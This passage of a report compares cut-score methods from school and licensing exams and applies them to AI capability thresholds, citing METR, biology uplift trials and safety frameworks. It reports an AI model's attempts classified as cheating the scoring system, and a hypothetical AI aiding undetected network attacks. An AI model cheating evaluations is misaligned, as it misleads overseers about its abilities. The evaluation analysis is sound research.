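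The bookmark cut was four points lower, a gap that different judges or a different description can't explain. Davis-Becker and Buckendahl suggest that the bookmark method itself caused it, because judges who disagree with the order of the questions in the booklet tend to place their bookmarks too early.

Näsström and Nyström's own study is a better test of agreement because it used different judges for each method. The test was a 2004 Swedish national mathematics test scored out of 40. Eleven teachers set cut scores with Angoff's method. For the borderline group method, another 44 teachers predicted the grades of their 948 students about a month before the test, without seeing it. The median scores of the students on the borderlines became the cut scores.

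| Grade | Angoff | Borderline group |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 10 | 9 |
| Pass with distinction | 22 | 19 |

The teachers who made the predictions had no question ratings or failure rates to copy, so the closeness of the two cuts for a pass supports reproducibility. Even so, when Näsström and Nyström applied both sets of cuts to a national sample of 6,561 students, 890 (about one in seven) got different grades from the two sets. About three-quarters of these students were at the boundary for a distinction.

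Separate judges can still share errors. All of these teachers knew the same national objectives and grade descriptions, and many had helped to develop the tests or had served on earlier Angoff panels. If Swedish mathematics teachers in general expected too little for a pass, both methods would have set the cut score too low. Näsström and Nyström also compared the borderline-group results with students' course grades and found that 79% matched. But course grades are teachers' judgments too, so they are a much less independent check than an employer's or a university's assessment would be.

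An organiser can make a second method more informative by reducing its overlap with the first. The second panel can have different kinds of judges, interpret the description for itself, and set its cut before learning the first panel's result or failure rate. The organiser can also choose methods with opposite biases, such as ordinary Angoff ratings and yes/no ratings. If both put the cut for the highest level near 85%, neither bias is likely to be large.

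### The dispute over the national assessment

The most prominent attempt to check cut scores against outside evidence concerned the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests samples of American pupils in grades 4, 8 and 12. In 1992, its Governing Board set cuts for basic, proficient and advanced performance in reading and mathematics. The judges used Angoff's method for questions with right and wrong answers, and chose samples of pupils' work to represent the borderlines on longer questions. The National Academies' *Setting Achievement Levels* (2017) reports that the Board chose Angoff's method partly because it gives stable results with small standard errors. A cut score must be reliable to be valid, but a reliable cut score can still be wrong.

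A panel of the National Academy of Education, with Shepard as principal investigator and Linn as co-chair, evaluated the new levels. It compared the results of the national assessment with several other sources:

- Teachers in grades 4 and 8 compared their pupils' classwork with the descriptions of the levels and classified each pupil, as in the contrasting groups method.
- The researchers gave pupils separate tests.
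- They looked at results from Advanced Placement exams, which let high school students earn college credit, and from the SAT, a college admissions test.
- They also used an international mathematics test for 13-year-olds and state tests, including Kentucky's.

Viadero (1993) reported in Education Week, in *Yet Another Report Assails NAEP Assessment Methods*, that in all but one case more students reached the basic, proficient and advanced levels on the other evidence than on the national assessment. Shepard, Glaser and colleagues (1993) concluded in *Setting Performance Standards For Student Achievement* that the 1992 levels were unreasonably high. They recommended that the Board stop using Angoff's method, which they called "fundamentally flawed", and stop reporting the 1992 results by level.

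In a related study, 14 mathematics educators who had taken no part in setting the levels sorted the test questions into basic, proficient and advanced. The researchers used their sorting to calculate a range for each cut score. The National Academies' *Validity of the Achievement Levels* (2017) reports that all but one of the official cuts fell outside these ranges. But other experts had revised the descriptions of the levels after the original judges set their cuts, so the two groups used different performance standards. The Board had also lowered the official mathematics cuts by one standard error. The mismatch therefore doesn't show that either group misjudged the questions.

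The Board's chairman, Mark Musick, and other testing experts replied that Angoff's method was commonly used and that the critics had ignored evidence in its favour. In Kentucky's own assessment, for example, the share of students who reached the levels was similar to the share on the national assessment. Musick added that setting standards was a matter of policy and informed judgment, not a scientific search for the truth. *Alternative Approaches to Setting Performance Standards* (Beaton, Linn and Bohrnstedt, 2012) names Cizek as another defender of the process.

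Specialists also argued about whether judges could do what Angoff's method required. Edward Haertel, a measurement researcher, objected that the imagined borderline pupils had a mix of skills found in no real pupil, so even a judge with long teaching experience couldn't know how they would perform. Mark Reckase, who had helped run the exercises, answered that teachers do complicated mental tasks every day, that the judges had extensive training, and that no solid evidence showed they had done the task badly.

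The critics made two separate charges, that the cuts were too high and that Angoff's method was unsound, and the comparisons bear directly only on the first. Judges can set a high cut with a sound method if they aim high, and the National Academies describe the 1992 levels as somewhat "aspirational". The Board later replaced Angoff's method with a form of the bookmark method. Beaton and colleagues report that the revised methods still sometimes produced advanced cuts that virtually no student reached. If different methods both give very high cuts, the cause may be something they share, such as ambitious descriptions of the levels. (The evidence is only suggestive, because the Board used the methods on different tests.)

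Some of the critics' comparisons probably shared errors as well. To compare the national assessment with the SAT, for example, the researchers had to judge which SAT scores represented proficient and advanced work. If they set those scores too low, they may have set the standard too low in other comparisons too. Students also had little reason to try hard on the national assessment, whereas their Advanced Placement and SAT results affected their chances at college. Lower effort would make the national levels look strict beside those exams wherever the cuts were set. Agreement among these comparisons is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent ones.

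The teachers' classifications are harder to dismiss. The teachers were different judges using a different method, and they worked from descriptions of the national levels. The method's known bias also wouldn't explain a lower cut for the proficient level if the teachers considered fewer than half their pupils proficient. But the teachers may have been generous to their own pupils, and the comparison alone can't rule that out.

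### What later comparisons added

The National Research Council's *Setting Reasonable and Useful Performance Standards* (1999) repeated the judgment that the process was "fundamentally flawed" and recommended replacing it. But when the National Academies evaluated the levels again in 2017, the Board still used its original 1992 cuts for reading and mathematics, except in grade 12 mathematics.

The 2017 evaluation repeated some of the earlier comparisons, and its figures show how unstable this kind of evidence can be. In 1992, the number of Advanced Placement English results of 3 or higher, a common requirement for college credit, equalled about 4% of the year's high school graduates, and 4% of grade 12 students reached the advanced level on the national reading assessment. By 2013, the first figure had risen to more than 14% and the second only to 5%. Many more students were taking the Advanced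 Placement exams by then, so the growing gap doesn't show that the advanced cut had become too strict.

In 2011, the national assessment and TIMSS, an international test with its own advanced level, classified similar shares of American students as advanced in mathematics in grade 8 but not in grade 4. The figures were 8% on the national assessment and 7% on TIMSS in grade 8, and 7% and 13% in grade 4. Researchers used a statistical link between the two tests to estimate that about 41% of Singapore's grade 8 students would have reached the American advanced level in 2003, compared with about 5% of American students. Students could clearly reach the level, but that doesn't establish that it matched the Board's description of advanced work.

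Comparisons with the states' own cut scores are an even weaker check on the national cuts. The federal government mapped each state's proficient cut onto the national scale partly to encourage states to set more demanding ones. In grade 4 reading, the number of states whose proficient cut was below the national cut for *basic* fell from 35 in 2009 to 26 in 2013. If states raise their cuts to match the national assessment, the resulting agreement can't confirm the national cuts. The National Academies therefore do not accept these comparisons as independent evidence.

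Evidence about college readiness comes closer to an outcome people care about. Researchers matched students' 2009 grade 12 results on the national test with their SAT scores. They then estimated the national test score at which students had a given chance of scoring at least 500 on the SAT section in the same subject, a benchmark for readiness.

| Chance of at least 500 on the SAT section | Mathematics score | Reading score |
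|---|---|---|
| 50% | 164 | 302 |
| 67% | 169 | 313 |
| 80% | 175 | 325 |
| *Official proficient cut* | *176* | *302* |

In reading, the proficient cut equals the score that gives a 50% chance of being ready for college. In mathematics, it is 12 points above that score and almost matches the score for an 80% chance. So whether "proficient" means ready for college depends on how sure of readiness someone wants to be, which is another judgment about what is good enough. The National Academies found the mathematics result puzzling and called for more research. They note that educators may have aimed too high when resetting the grade 12 mathematics cuts in 2005, but also that science and engineering courses require more mathematics than others do.

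In reviewing the 1992 process, the National Academies found that the studies of the descriptions had met professional guidelines. But the judges had set the cuts using different descriptions from the final ones, and the Board had not since tried to set new cuts from the most current descriptions. This weakens the link between the descriptions and the cut scores, even if another method would give the same scores. The National Academies also couldn't establish whether the Board had considered the 1993 comparisons before it adopted the cuts. They endorsed future research connecting scores to outcomes such as performance in college.

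The Board commissioned a review of the evidence as part of its response to the 2017 evaluation. In August 2023, it adopted a resolution supporting more studies that link its results to other data. Davidson, in *NAEP Achievement Levels Validity Argument Report*, found that the levels relate meaningfully to other measures. For example, grade 12 students at higher mathematics levels were more likely to go to college. But almost any sensible cut scores would produce that pattern, because students with higher scores tend to do better whether the cut score is 160 or 180. Davidson does not try to decide whether the cut scores are correct. She leaves it to the federal commissioner of education statistics to decide whether the levels should lose their official "trial" status, which they had held for decades.

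### Using outcomes to limit the cut score

Kane's later work suggests that a board can use outside evidence to estimate the lowest and highest reasonable cut scores, a more modest goal than confirming a single one. Extending the earlier reasoning about drug doses, the board looks for the range of scores in which higher performance goes with noticeably better outcomes.

Suppose a licensing board knows how often new practitioners with different exam scores make a serious mistake in their first year.

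| Exam score | Practitioners who make a serious mistake |
|---|---|
| 45 | 30% |
| 55 | 29% |
| 65 | 17% |
| 75 | 8% |
| 85 | 7% |

People who score 55 are hardly safer than people who score 45, so a cut below 55 would protect the public very little. Above 75, a stricter cut would exclude competent people for almost no gain in safety. These findings would be strong evidence against a cut of 45 or 85, even if two methods had agreed on it. They wouldn't settle a disagreement between an Angoff cut of 60 and a contrasting-groups cut of 70, because in that range a stricter cut improves safety but also excludes more competent people.

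Such evidence is often incomplete. A board seldom finds out how the people it failed would have performed, so the lower part of the table may be missing. Someone also has to decide which outcome matters. Beaton and colleagues favour considering cut scores that predict later success, but they acknowledge that a panel would still have to judge which course grade is good enough, and that the data would be expensive.

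Kane accepts that the final choice remains a judgment and is partly arbitrary. He thinks people should ask whether the resulting decisions are reasonable, broadly acceptable and mostly beneficial, rather than whether the board found the right number. Dorn's objection applies here, since a cut score can be popular and have good effects without any sound basis. The outcome data partly address the objection, because they can provide evidence against a cut score that everybody likes.

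### When disagreement should lower confidence

A gap between two methods is not always a reason to doubt a cut score. One exercise may have failed for reasons that don't affect the other, as when Pennsylvania based a borderline-group cut on two pupils. Statisticians can sometimes predict the gap from the methods' rules, as when most test takers are masters and the contrasting-groups cut falls below Angoff's. The two results are then consistent, though the board still has to decide which one suits its purpose. A board that deliberately asks two panels different questions also has no reason to expect the same answer from both.

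Disagreement should lower confidence when both methods suit the test, both panels did their work properly and meant to represent the same performance standard, and the gap is larger than chance and the methods' rules can explain. The board can then no longer claim that its cut score follows from the description alone. It may still have other good reasons for choosing that score, such as evidence about outcomes or a view about which mistakes are worse.

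How much the doubt about a cut score matters depends on how many people score between the two methods' cuts, even when the methods nearly agree. If the cuts are a point apart, that agreement is very little evidence about whether the candidates who score between them should pass.

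## AI evaluations in which two ways of judging gave different answers

In the studies of school and licensing exams, the cut score varied, but nobody disputed the test takers' scores. A pupil in Kansas who answered 40 questions correctly had a score of 40 whichever panel set the pass mark. Evaluators of AI systems can also disagree about what score a system earned, or about which test measures the ability that worries them.

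No published study appears to have applied two standard-setting methods to one AI evaluation. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* comes close, but in that study AI models were the judges and 73 students took the exam. Teachers using a modified Angoff method set the pass mark at 64.67%, and AI models using the same method set it at 64.48%. Either mark would fail 21 students. The Cohen method, which derives the pass mark from the scores of the strongest students, gave 68.20% and would fail 26.

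In the nearest cases with AI systems as the test takers, the difference lay in the operational cut, the score or the ability that the researchers measured. Variation in the score adds to variation in the cut. If the two vary independently, with standard deviations σ_s and σ_c, the gap between them has a standard deviation of

√(σ_s² + σ_c²).

Suppose a developer would accept several scoring rules and several standard-setting methods. Across these, a model's score averages 58 and the cut score averages 50, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6. If only the cut score varied, the model would reach it under about 91% of the possible choices. If the model's score varied too, this would fall to 83%. Adding judges or methods to the standard-setting exercise wouldn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from the model's score.

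### Different cuts for the same results

*How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) changes little except the cut score. Its method, which resembles contrasting groups, compares an automatic metric's scores with separate labels of what was correct, fits a curve relating the two, and uses the curve to find a threshold. On one data set, with a target of 80% confidence, three kinds of curve gave thresholds of 0.54, 0.559 and 0.597. All three met the target almost exactly, so the target gives no reason to prefer one of them. The highest threshold is only 1.11 times the lowest, but these are three versions of one method, and a method that works differently might give a result further away.

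AI developers often use the performance of human experts as a reference point instead of holding a standard-setting exercise. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one of two main ways to set a capability threshold. The other is to work out what level of ability would create an unacceptable risk. The two could easily give different cut scores on the same test, since a criminal may need more or less ability than an expert has.

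An expert baseline can have more than one value. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two baselines from 19 scientists with doctorates, who answered 108 questions about what had gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. The median expert scored 42%, while the consensus baseline, presumably calculated by pooling the experts' answers, was 54%. All the models OpenAI tested scored below both figures, so the choice of baseline didn't affect whether they passed. But a model with between 46 and 58 correct answers would have scored above the median expert and below the consensus baseline.

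*EverydayBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on everyday digital work, checked how much its pass mark affected the results. An attempt normally passes if its overall score is at least 85% and no part of the work scores below 3 out of 5. The paper recalculated the results of 1,463 attempts by 19 systems with pass marks from 75% to 95%. The ranking changed noticeably only at 95%, where 7.4% of attempts passed and two systems had no passes.

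A stable ranking helps someone choose between systems, but it doesn't help a developer decide whether one system has reached a capability threshold, because that depends on the system's own result rather than its rank.

### Different scores for the same work

Many AI evaluations ask for written answers, and developers often use another AI model to grade them. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) gives an idea of how much the choice of grader can matter, although it used essays written by people. The researchers compared AI graders with reference scores on essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and kept the pass mark at 600 points. Of all the essays, 56% passed by the reference scores but failed by the scores of the harshest of the cheap graders.

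The researchers then used 100 essays with known scores to correct the grader's average severity. This reduced wrongful failures to 10% of all essays, but another 16% passed when they should have failed. Such a correction removes a grader's general harshness, but the grader still disagrees with the reference about individual essays.

Two ways of scoring can produce similar pass rates while passing different work. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) applied three styles of refereeing from wargames to 378 submissions. Fixed rules decide the outcome in the rigid style, the referee uses its own judgment in the free style, and the semi-rigid style falls in between. The rigid method passed 271 submissions, and Claude Opus 5, an AI model refereeing in the free style, passed 280. Claude reversed 47 of the rigid method's decisions, passing 28 submissions that had failed and failing 19 that had passed.

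Much of that disagreement came from the referee's own inconsistency. The free referee's decisions differed from the rigid ones on 12.4% of submissions, but 7.9% changed when the same referee repeated the exercise. Only the remaining 4.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 8.3, are evidence of a difference between the methods. Separating method variance from panel variance poses the same problem, but it is easier to solve here because an AI referee can repeat its work without remembering its earlier answers.

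*AgentStripes* (2026) describes a system for rating the maturity of AI agents from a file of evidence about each one. The agent's overall level stayed the same in all eight cases where only the panel of judges changed, but in only 11 of 22 cases where the file changed too. Eight cases are too few to show that panels don't matter, but in another 30 reruns, which changed the panel and one other condition, the level stayed the same 27 times. The evidence collected about an agent may therefore affect its level more than the choice of judges does.

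The two panels agreed much more closely on individual ratings in the 22 cases than on levels. When both panels rated the same ability, their ratings were within one step of each other 99.8% of the time. More than half of the differences arose because one panel rated an ability that the other left unassessed.

Evaluators can also disagree about how to measure ability from right and wrong answers. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, tested seven AI models on eight sets of questions and compared the percentage correct with an ability estimate from item response theory. The two methods generally ranked the models in the same order, but one model that answered the same share of questions correctly in two sets received a higher ability estimate on the set with harder questions. A cut score in percentages and one in ability units could therefore lead to different decisions about that model, even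 if both were meant to represent the same capability threshold.

Jo and Wilson warn that methods developed for people may fit AI systems badly. These methods treat mistakes as random, whereas an AI model may consistently fail when someone rewords a question. A benchmark usually includes only one wording of each question, so the score mixes the model's ability with its reaction to that wording.

### How METR scored cheating

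In June 2026, METR, a non-profit research group, published three widely different estimates of the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model (METR, 2026). A 50% time horizon is the time a person would need for tasks that the AI completes half the time (eWEEK, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). It doesn't measure how long the AI can keep running.

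A simple version of the calculation assumes that an AI's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% time horizon and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Researchers record the AI's successes and failures on tasks of many lengths, then find the values of h and β that fit them best.

METR classified some of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts as cheating, so it had to decide what result to record for them. The table shows the effect of this decision and whether the model would reach the cut scores of two hypothetical panels, one set at 40 hours (a working week) and the other at 160 hours (about a working month).

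| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Reaches 40 hours? | Reaches 160 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No | No |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes | No |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes | Yes |

The imaginary cuts differ by a factor of four and the scores by a factor of more than 20. If both panels met again and agreed on 40 hours, the decision would still depend on how METR treated the cheating. A cut of four hours would avoid this problem, because all three estimates and the lower ends of both intervals are above it.

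How to score an attempt in which the model cheated depends partly on the performance standard. If the capability threshold is the ability to do a skilled engineer's work, an attempt that only fools the scoring system is a failure. If the concern is that a model might get around the controls on it, successful cheating may be evidence of that ability, though it still doesn't show that the model could have done the task honestly. Leaving out these attempts isn't neutral, because it left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have been especially informative.

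METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, so METR had a rule before it saw these results. It still didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement, and it drew on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI progress to judge the model. A rule set in advance stops an evaluator from choosing the most convenient result, but it can't make up for missing or misleading data.

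Other choices, such as the required success rate, can also change a time horizon. In the formula, the 80% time horizon is h × 4^(−1/β), so when β is 2 it is half the 50% horizon. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's approach to a collection of mathematical programming problems, reports 80% horizons of roughly half the 50% horizon for many models. It also warns that each horizon depends on how researchers measure human time. If they time the fastest solvers instead of average ones, every problem counts as shorter, and an AI with the same successes gets a shorter horizon.

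### Written tests and laboratory work in biology

Written tests suggest that AI models know a great deal relevant to helping an untrained person make a biological weapon. The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting and colleagues, 2025) has questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the leading model at the time outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions in the experts' own specialities.

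Newer models do well on similar tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory methods for viruses and other organisms that infect people. Human experts scored 31%. Models don't always beat experts on written tests, however. The models in OpenAI's 2025 report beat the average human score of 40% on virology troubleshooting but did worse than experts on general laboratory procedures.

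A model that answers questions well might still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and AI models, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. The participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, without training in the techniques. The three core tasks represent steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus.

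Four people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three tasks, as did five with only the internet (6.6%). The trial ran from June to August 2025 and used the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of their safety filters switched off. Those models are now more than a year old.

Zhang and colleagues also compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. The models were from about the same period, but the tasks were done on paper or a computer. The table shows results from both studies.

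| Task | Novices with AI models | Novices with internet only | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 10.4% | 31.0% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 5.1% | 22.2% |
| Growing cells in the laboratory | 68.8% | 55.3% | Not tested |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | Not tested |

Across all their tests, Zhang and colleagues describe novices as 4.16 times more accurate with AI models than without them, but this figure is an odds ratio. In their adjusted results, the novices' accuracy rose about 3.4 times, from about 5% to just over 17%. The written tests had only ten participants, who alternated between working with and without AI models. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, which may have put them at a disadvantage if the novices had longer.

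The laboratory trial and the written tests differ mainly in what the researchers measured. A model can give a correct answer that a novice doesn't understand or lacks the manual skill to carry out. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells.

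Zhang and colleagues found that novices failed to use some of the models' ability even when the task involved no laboratory work. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% on its own, but novices using AI models scored 25.3%, below the experts' 32.5%. Poor use of the models is therefore one likely reason for the laboratory result. Hong and colleagues found that heavier users were no more successful at growing cells, so the problem isn't too little use.

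The trial is weak evidence that the models gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI models and 40.4% with them, but far fewer people succeeded in both groups. They estimate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If a developer had set its operational cut at doubling a novice's chance of success, this result couldn't have shown whether the models had reached it.

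The result also depends on how the researchers defined success. The group with AI models did better at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, although the differences were uncertain. They estimated from the combined data for all the tasks that AI models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A cut based on partial progress would therefore have made the models look more dangerous than one based on finishing all three tasks.

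Hong and colleagues changed some of their criteria. When early success rates were low, they introduced an easier pipetting standard that let participants move on to other tasks. After the trial ended, they also revised the amount of virus needed for success. They didn't yet know which participants had used AI models, so they couldn't have chosen the new amount to favour one group.

### What STREAM asks developers to report

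Readers can't judge how much a cut score matters if a developer publishes a score without explaining what would count as dangerous. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological ability, with 28 criteria on which a developer's report can earn full, half or no credit.

One criterion concerns the link between scores and capabilities. For half credit, the developer must say whether a score on the test could be strong evidence that a model has or lacks the capability of concern. For full credit, the developer must give the score ranges that would be such evidence, briefly justify them, and say whether it set them before or after running the test. If a test isn't central to the safety assessment, the developer only has to say so.

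McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the criterion with an invented test on which human novices score 60%, which serves as the cut. The developer registers in advance that a lower score would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability, while a score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence that it has the ability and would call for further testing.

The biology results suggest why a developer might treat high and low scores differently. A model that can't answer questions about laboratory problems is unlikely to guide a novice through them, but the difference between the written tests and the laboratory trial suggests that a model may answer well and still be unable to do so.

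Under other STREAM criteria, developers should report how many times they ran a test, how uncertain the result is and what results they got under different testing conditions. If an AI model graded the answers, they should say whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other AI graders. They should also describe notable disagreements about what the results mean.

Like McCaslin and colleagues, Gekker and colleagues want developers to set thresholds before testing. They add that experts looking at the results should be able to agree on whether a model has exceeded the threshold. METR's experience suggests that a threshold stated only as a number of hours wouldn't be enough for this, because experts would also need to agree on how to count cheating.

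STREAM doesn't require a developer to set its score ranges by more than one method. A comparison with human experts can serve as the brief justification it asks for, even though OpenAI's two expert baselines were 12 percentage points apart. McCaslin and colleagues say that the standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer can earn full credit for a badly chosen cut score if it gives readers enough information to see the problem.

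## What follows for a capability threshold set by one expert panel

Suppose a developer asks 12 security specialists how many of 50 hacking tasks an AI system must complete before it counts as dangerous. The specialists use Angoff's method, their answers all fall between 27 and 31, and the developer adopts the average, 29, as the cut. The developer can reasonably expect 12 similar specialists using the same method to set a cut close to 29, but can't tell from the panel's agreement what cut a contrasting-groups study would have produced. In Kansas, panels of about 25 teachers using different methods set pass marks of 28 and 48 on the same reading test.

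This inference extrapolates from school and licensing exams, since nobody appears to have tried two standard-setting methods on the same AI threshold. The main reason to trust it is that part of the gap between cut scores comes from the methods' own rules, which stay the same when the examinee is a machine. A contrasting-groups cut, for example, would still fall as the share of capable systems in the sample rose. A developer that reports only how closely its experts agreed therefore leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of method, which adding experts wouldn't reduce.

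Multiplying an AI cut score by Jaeger's median ratio of 1.5 wouldn't give a valid margin of error, because that ratio comes from school and licensing tests and depends on how many methods each study compared and how far the cuts lay from zero. The gap between methods might be small for a capability with a specific demand, like the aerobic capacity that firefighters need, and large where the description is vague. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) observes that the thresholds in developers' safety frameworks are still largely qualitative.

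### Thresholds in current practice

In AI, a capability threshold is usually a substitute for a statement of how much risk is acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Developers often ask how much risk a model adds to a baseline, but their baselines differ, and some compare the model with human performance. The choice of baseline can change the threshold, just as the choice of method can change a cut score in testing.

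Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind the capability thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework 20% for defining its risk tolerance. The framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, but it doesn't explicitly connect the thresholds to that definition. A second panel checking a threshold would have to guess how the two are connected.

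Recent advice focuses on making thresholds easy to apply. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends making them specific enough that several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same verdict on a model. A numerical cut helps, because evaluators can easily tell that a model that completes 31 tasks has passed a cut of 29. But they can agree on that without having any reason to think that 29 was the right cut. Caban (2026) makes a similar point about scoring in *Measurement Without Validity*, where he uses "agreement on distortion" to describe agreement among raters who all see the same distorted evidence.

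Defining a cut score more precisely can also make it a worse measure of the danger it represents. Some researchers who took part in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) thought that the more exactly someone defines a red line, for example as a benchmark score, the less it captures the original risk.

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research shows that including a number in the definition may not prevent a dispute. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions for meeting the threshold. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI rather than something like extra computing power.

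In August 2026, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached this line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess for October was that progress had roughly doubled from a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the investigation, thinks Anthropic has crossed the line. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" it.

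The cut here is fixed at two, and the score is uncertain. But the choice of two matters a great deal, because it falls in the middle of METR's range. A cut of 1.25 would fall below the whole range, and a cut of 3.5 above it. A panel that asked how much acceleration would leave too little time for safety checks might have chosen any of the three.

### How AI systems differ from examinees

A licensing board can study thousands of candidates, but there are only a few leading AI models. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) questions whether they form a population that supports statistical conclusions. Models from one developer may share data and training methods, so 20 of them can provide less information than 20 unrelated candidates would. Hofstee's method makes little sense here, because nobody can say what share of AI models ought to fall below a threshold for dangerous capability.

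No one has an independent record of which models have the capability. Teachers know their pupils from a year of lessons, and a law firm knows which of its new lawyers are competent, but an AI developer runs the evaluation because it doesn't know whether the model could help an attacker. The outcome data that Kane would use to limit a cut score would include successful attacks.

Angoff judges have a related problem, since they must imagine an AI system that only just has the capability. Experienced teachers have met many borderline pupils, but a security specialist may never have used a borderline system, or may have used one without recognising it. AI systems also combine strengths and weaknesses in ways that few people do, so knowing which tasks a human beginner finds hard may not help much.

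On most exams too, one kind of error is worse than the other, but with a danger threshold, caution calls for moving the cut in the opposite direction. A cautious licensing board raises its pass mark because passing an incompetent surgeon is worse than failing a competent one. If a developer did the same with a danger threshold, its policy would become less safe, because the developer has to add safeguards only when an AI system reaches the threshold. A cautious developer therefore lowers the cut.

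### Two routes to one cut

Gekker and colleagues work through an example in which a decision maker fears that software developers at power plants or similar facilities could use AI to attack those facilities from inside. The performance standard might be that the AI system enables a developer without security training to spread malicious code through the network, probably undetected by standard security software. The figures that follow are invented.

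In the test-centered route, the 12 specialists estimate the chance that a borderline AI system would complete each of the 50 tasks.

| Type of task | Tasks | Average estimate | Expected number completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write working attack code | 15 | .80 | 12 |
| Find other machines and passwords | 15 | .60 | 9 |
| Move from one machine to another | 12 | .50 | 6 |
| Avoid detection | 8 | .25 | 2 |
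| Total | 50 | | 29 |

The examinee-centered method needs systems that clearly have the capability and systems that clearly lack it. The organiser could collect 24 systems of different ages and sizes, including some versions with fewer tools or less time. Ordinary software developers would then use each system to attack a replica of a plant's network. Observers who don't know the system's test score would judge whether it gave the developers the ability in question.

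| Tasks completed on the test | Systems | Judged capable | Percentage capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 10–19 | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| 20–29 | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| 30–39 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 40–50 | 4 | 3 | 75% |

The percentage reaches 50% in the middle of the fourth band, at 34.5, so the cut is 35. If the observers had called one more system in that band capable, the cut would be 30, almost the same as the Angoff cut; with one fewer, it would be 40. There are so few systems that changing one judgment can change whether the two methods appear to agree.

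The 50% rule also assumes that missing a capable system is as bad as a false alarm. If it is r times as bad, the cut should be at the score where the share of capable systems is 1/(1 + r). When r is 4, that share is 20% and the cut falls from 35 to 25. The Angoff cut doesn't include this ratio, so anyone comparing the two cuts has to decide separately how far to lower the Angoff cut.

The contrasting groups could consist of people instead of AI systems. Suppose professional testers, whom companies pay to break into their networks, complete 38 tasks on average, while ordinary developers complete 16. If the two groups' scores are equally spread out and the organiser gives the groups equal weight, the cut score is 27, halfway between the averages.

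*ClinConsensus* (2026) describes a real AI benchmark with a human reference group. Physicians wrote answers to 285 medical cases, and a separate group of physicians marked them against the same checklists that the benchmark uses for AI models. The cut is the physicians' average, rounded to 10 checklist items. The paper cites the contrasting groups and borderline group methods as precedents, but the average of one qualified group is neither. It has no unqualified group to contrast with, and an average physician is not a borderline one. In the hacking example, the same rule would give a cut of 38, although an attacker may do serious harm with less skill than an average professional. (*ClinConsensus* is careful not to call its cut a universal threshold for clinical safety.)

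| Route in the invented example | Cut |
|---|---|
| Angoff panel | 29 |
| AI systems tried on a replica network, errors equally bad | 35 |
| The same trial, missed dangers four times as bad | 25 |
| Professional testers contrasted with ordinary developers | 27 |
| Average professional tester | 38 |

Human groups are easier to find than AI systems with a known capability, and the organiser can recruit as many people as it can afford. But the same score may reflect different abilities in a person and a model. In biology, AI models that outscored experts on written tests gave beginners no clear advantage in the laboratory. If that pattern held for hacking, a cut score based on human results would be too low, and a trial in which people used the AI systems would be worth its extra cost.

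### Turning a gap into time

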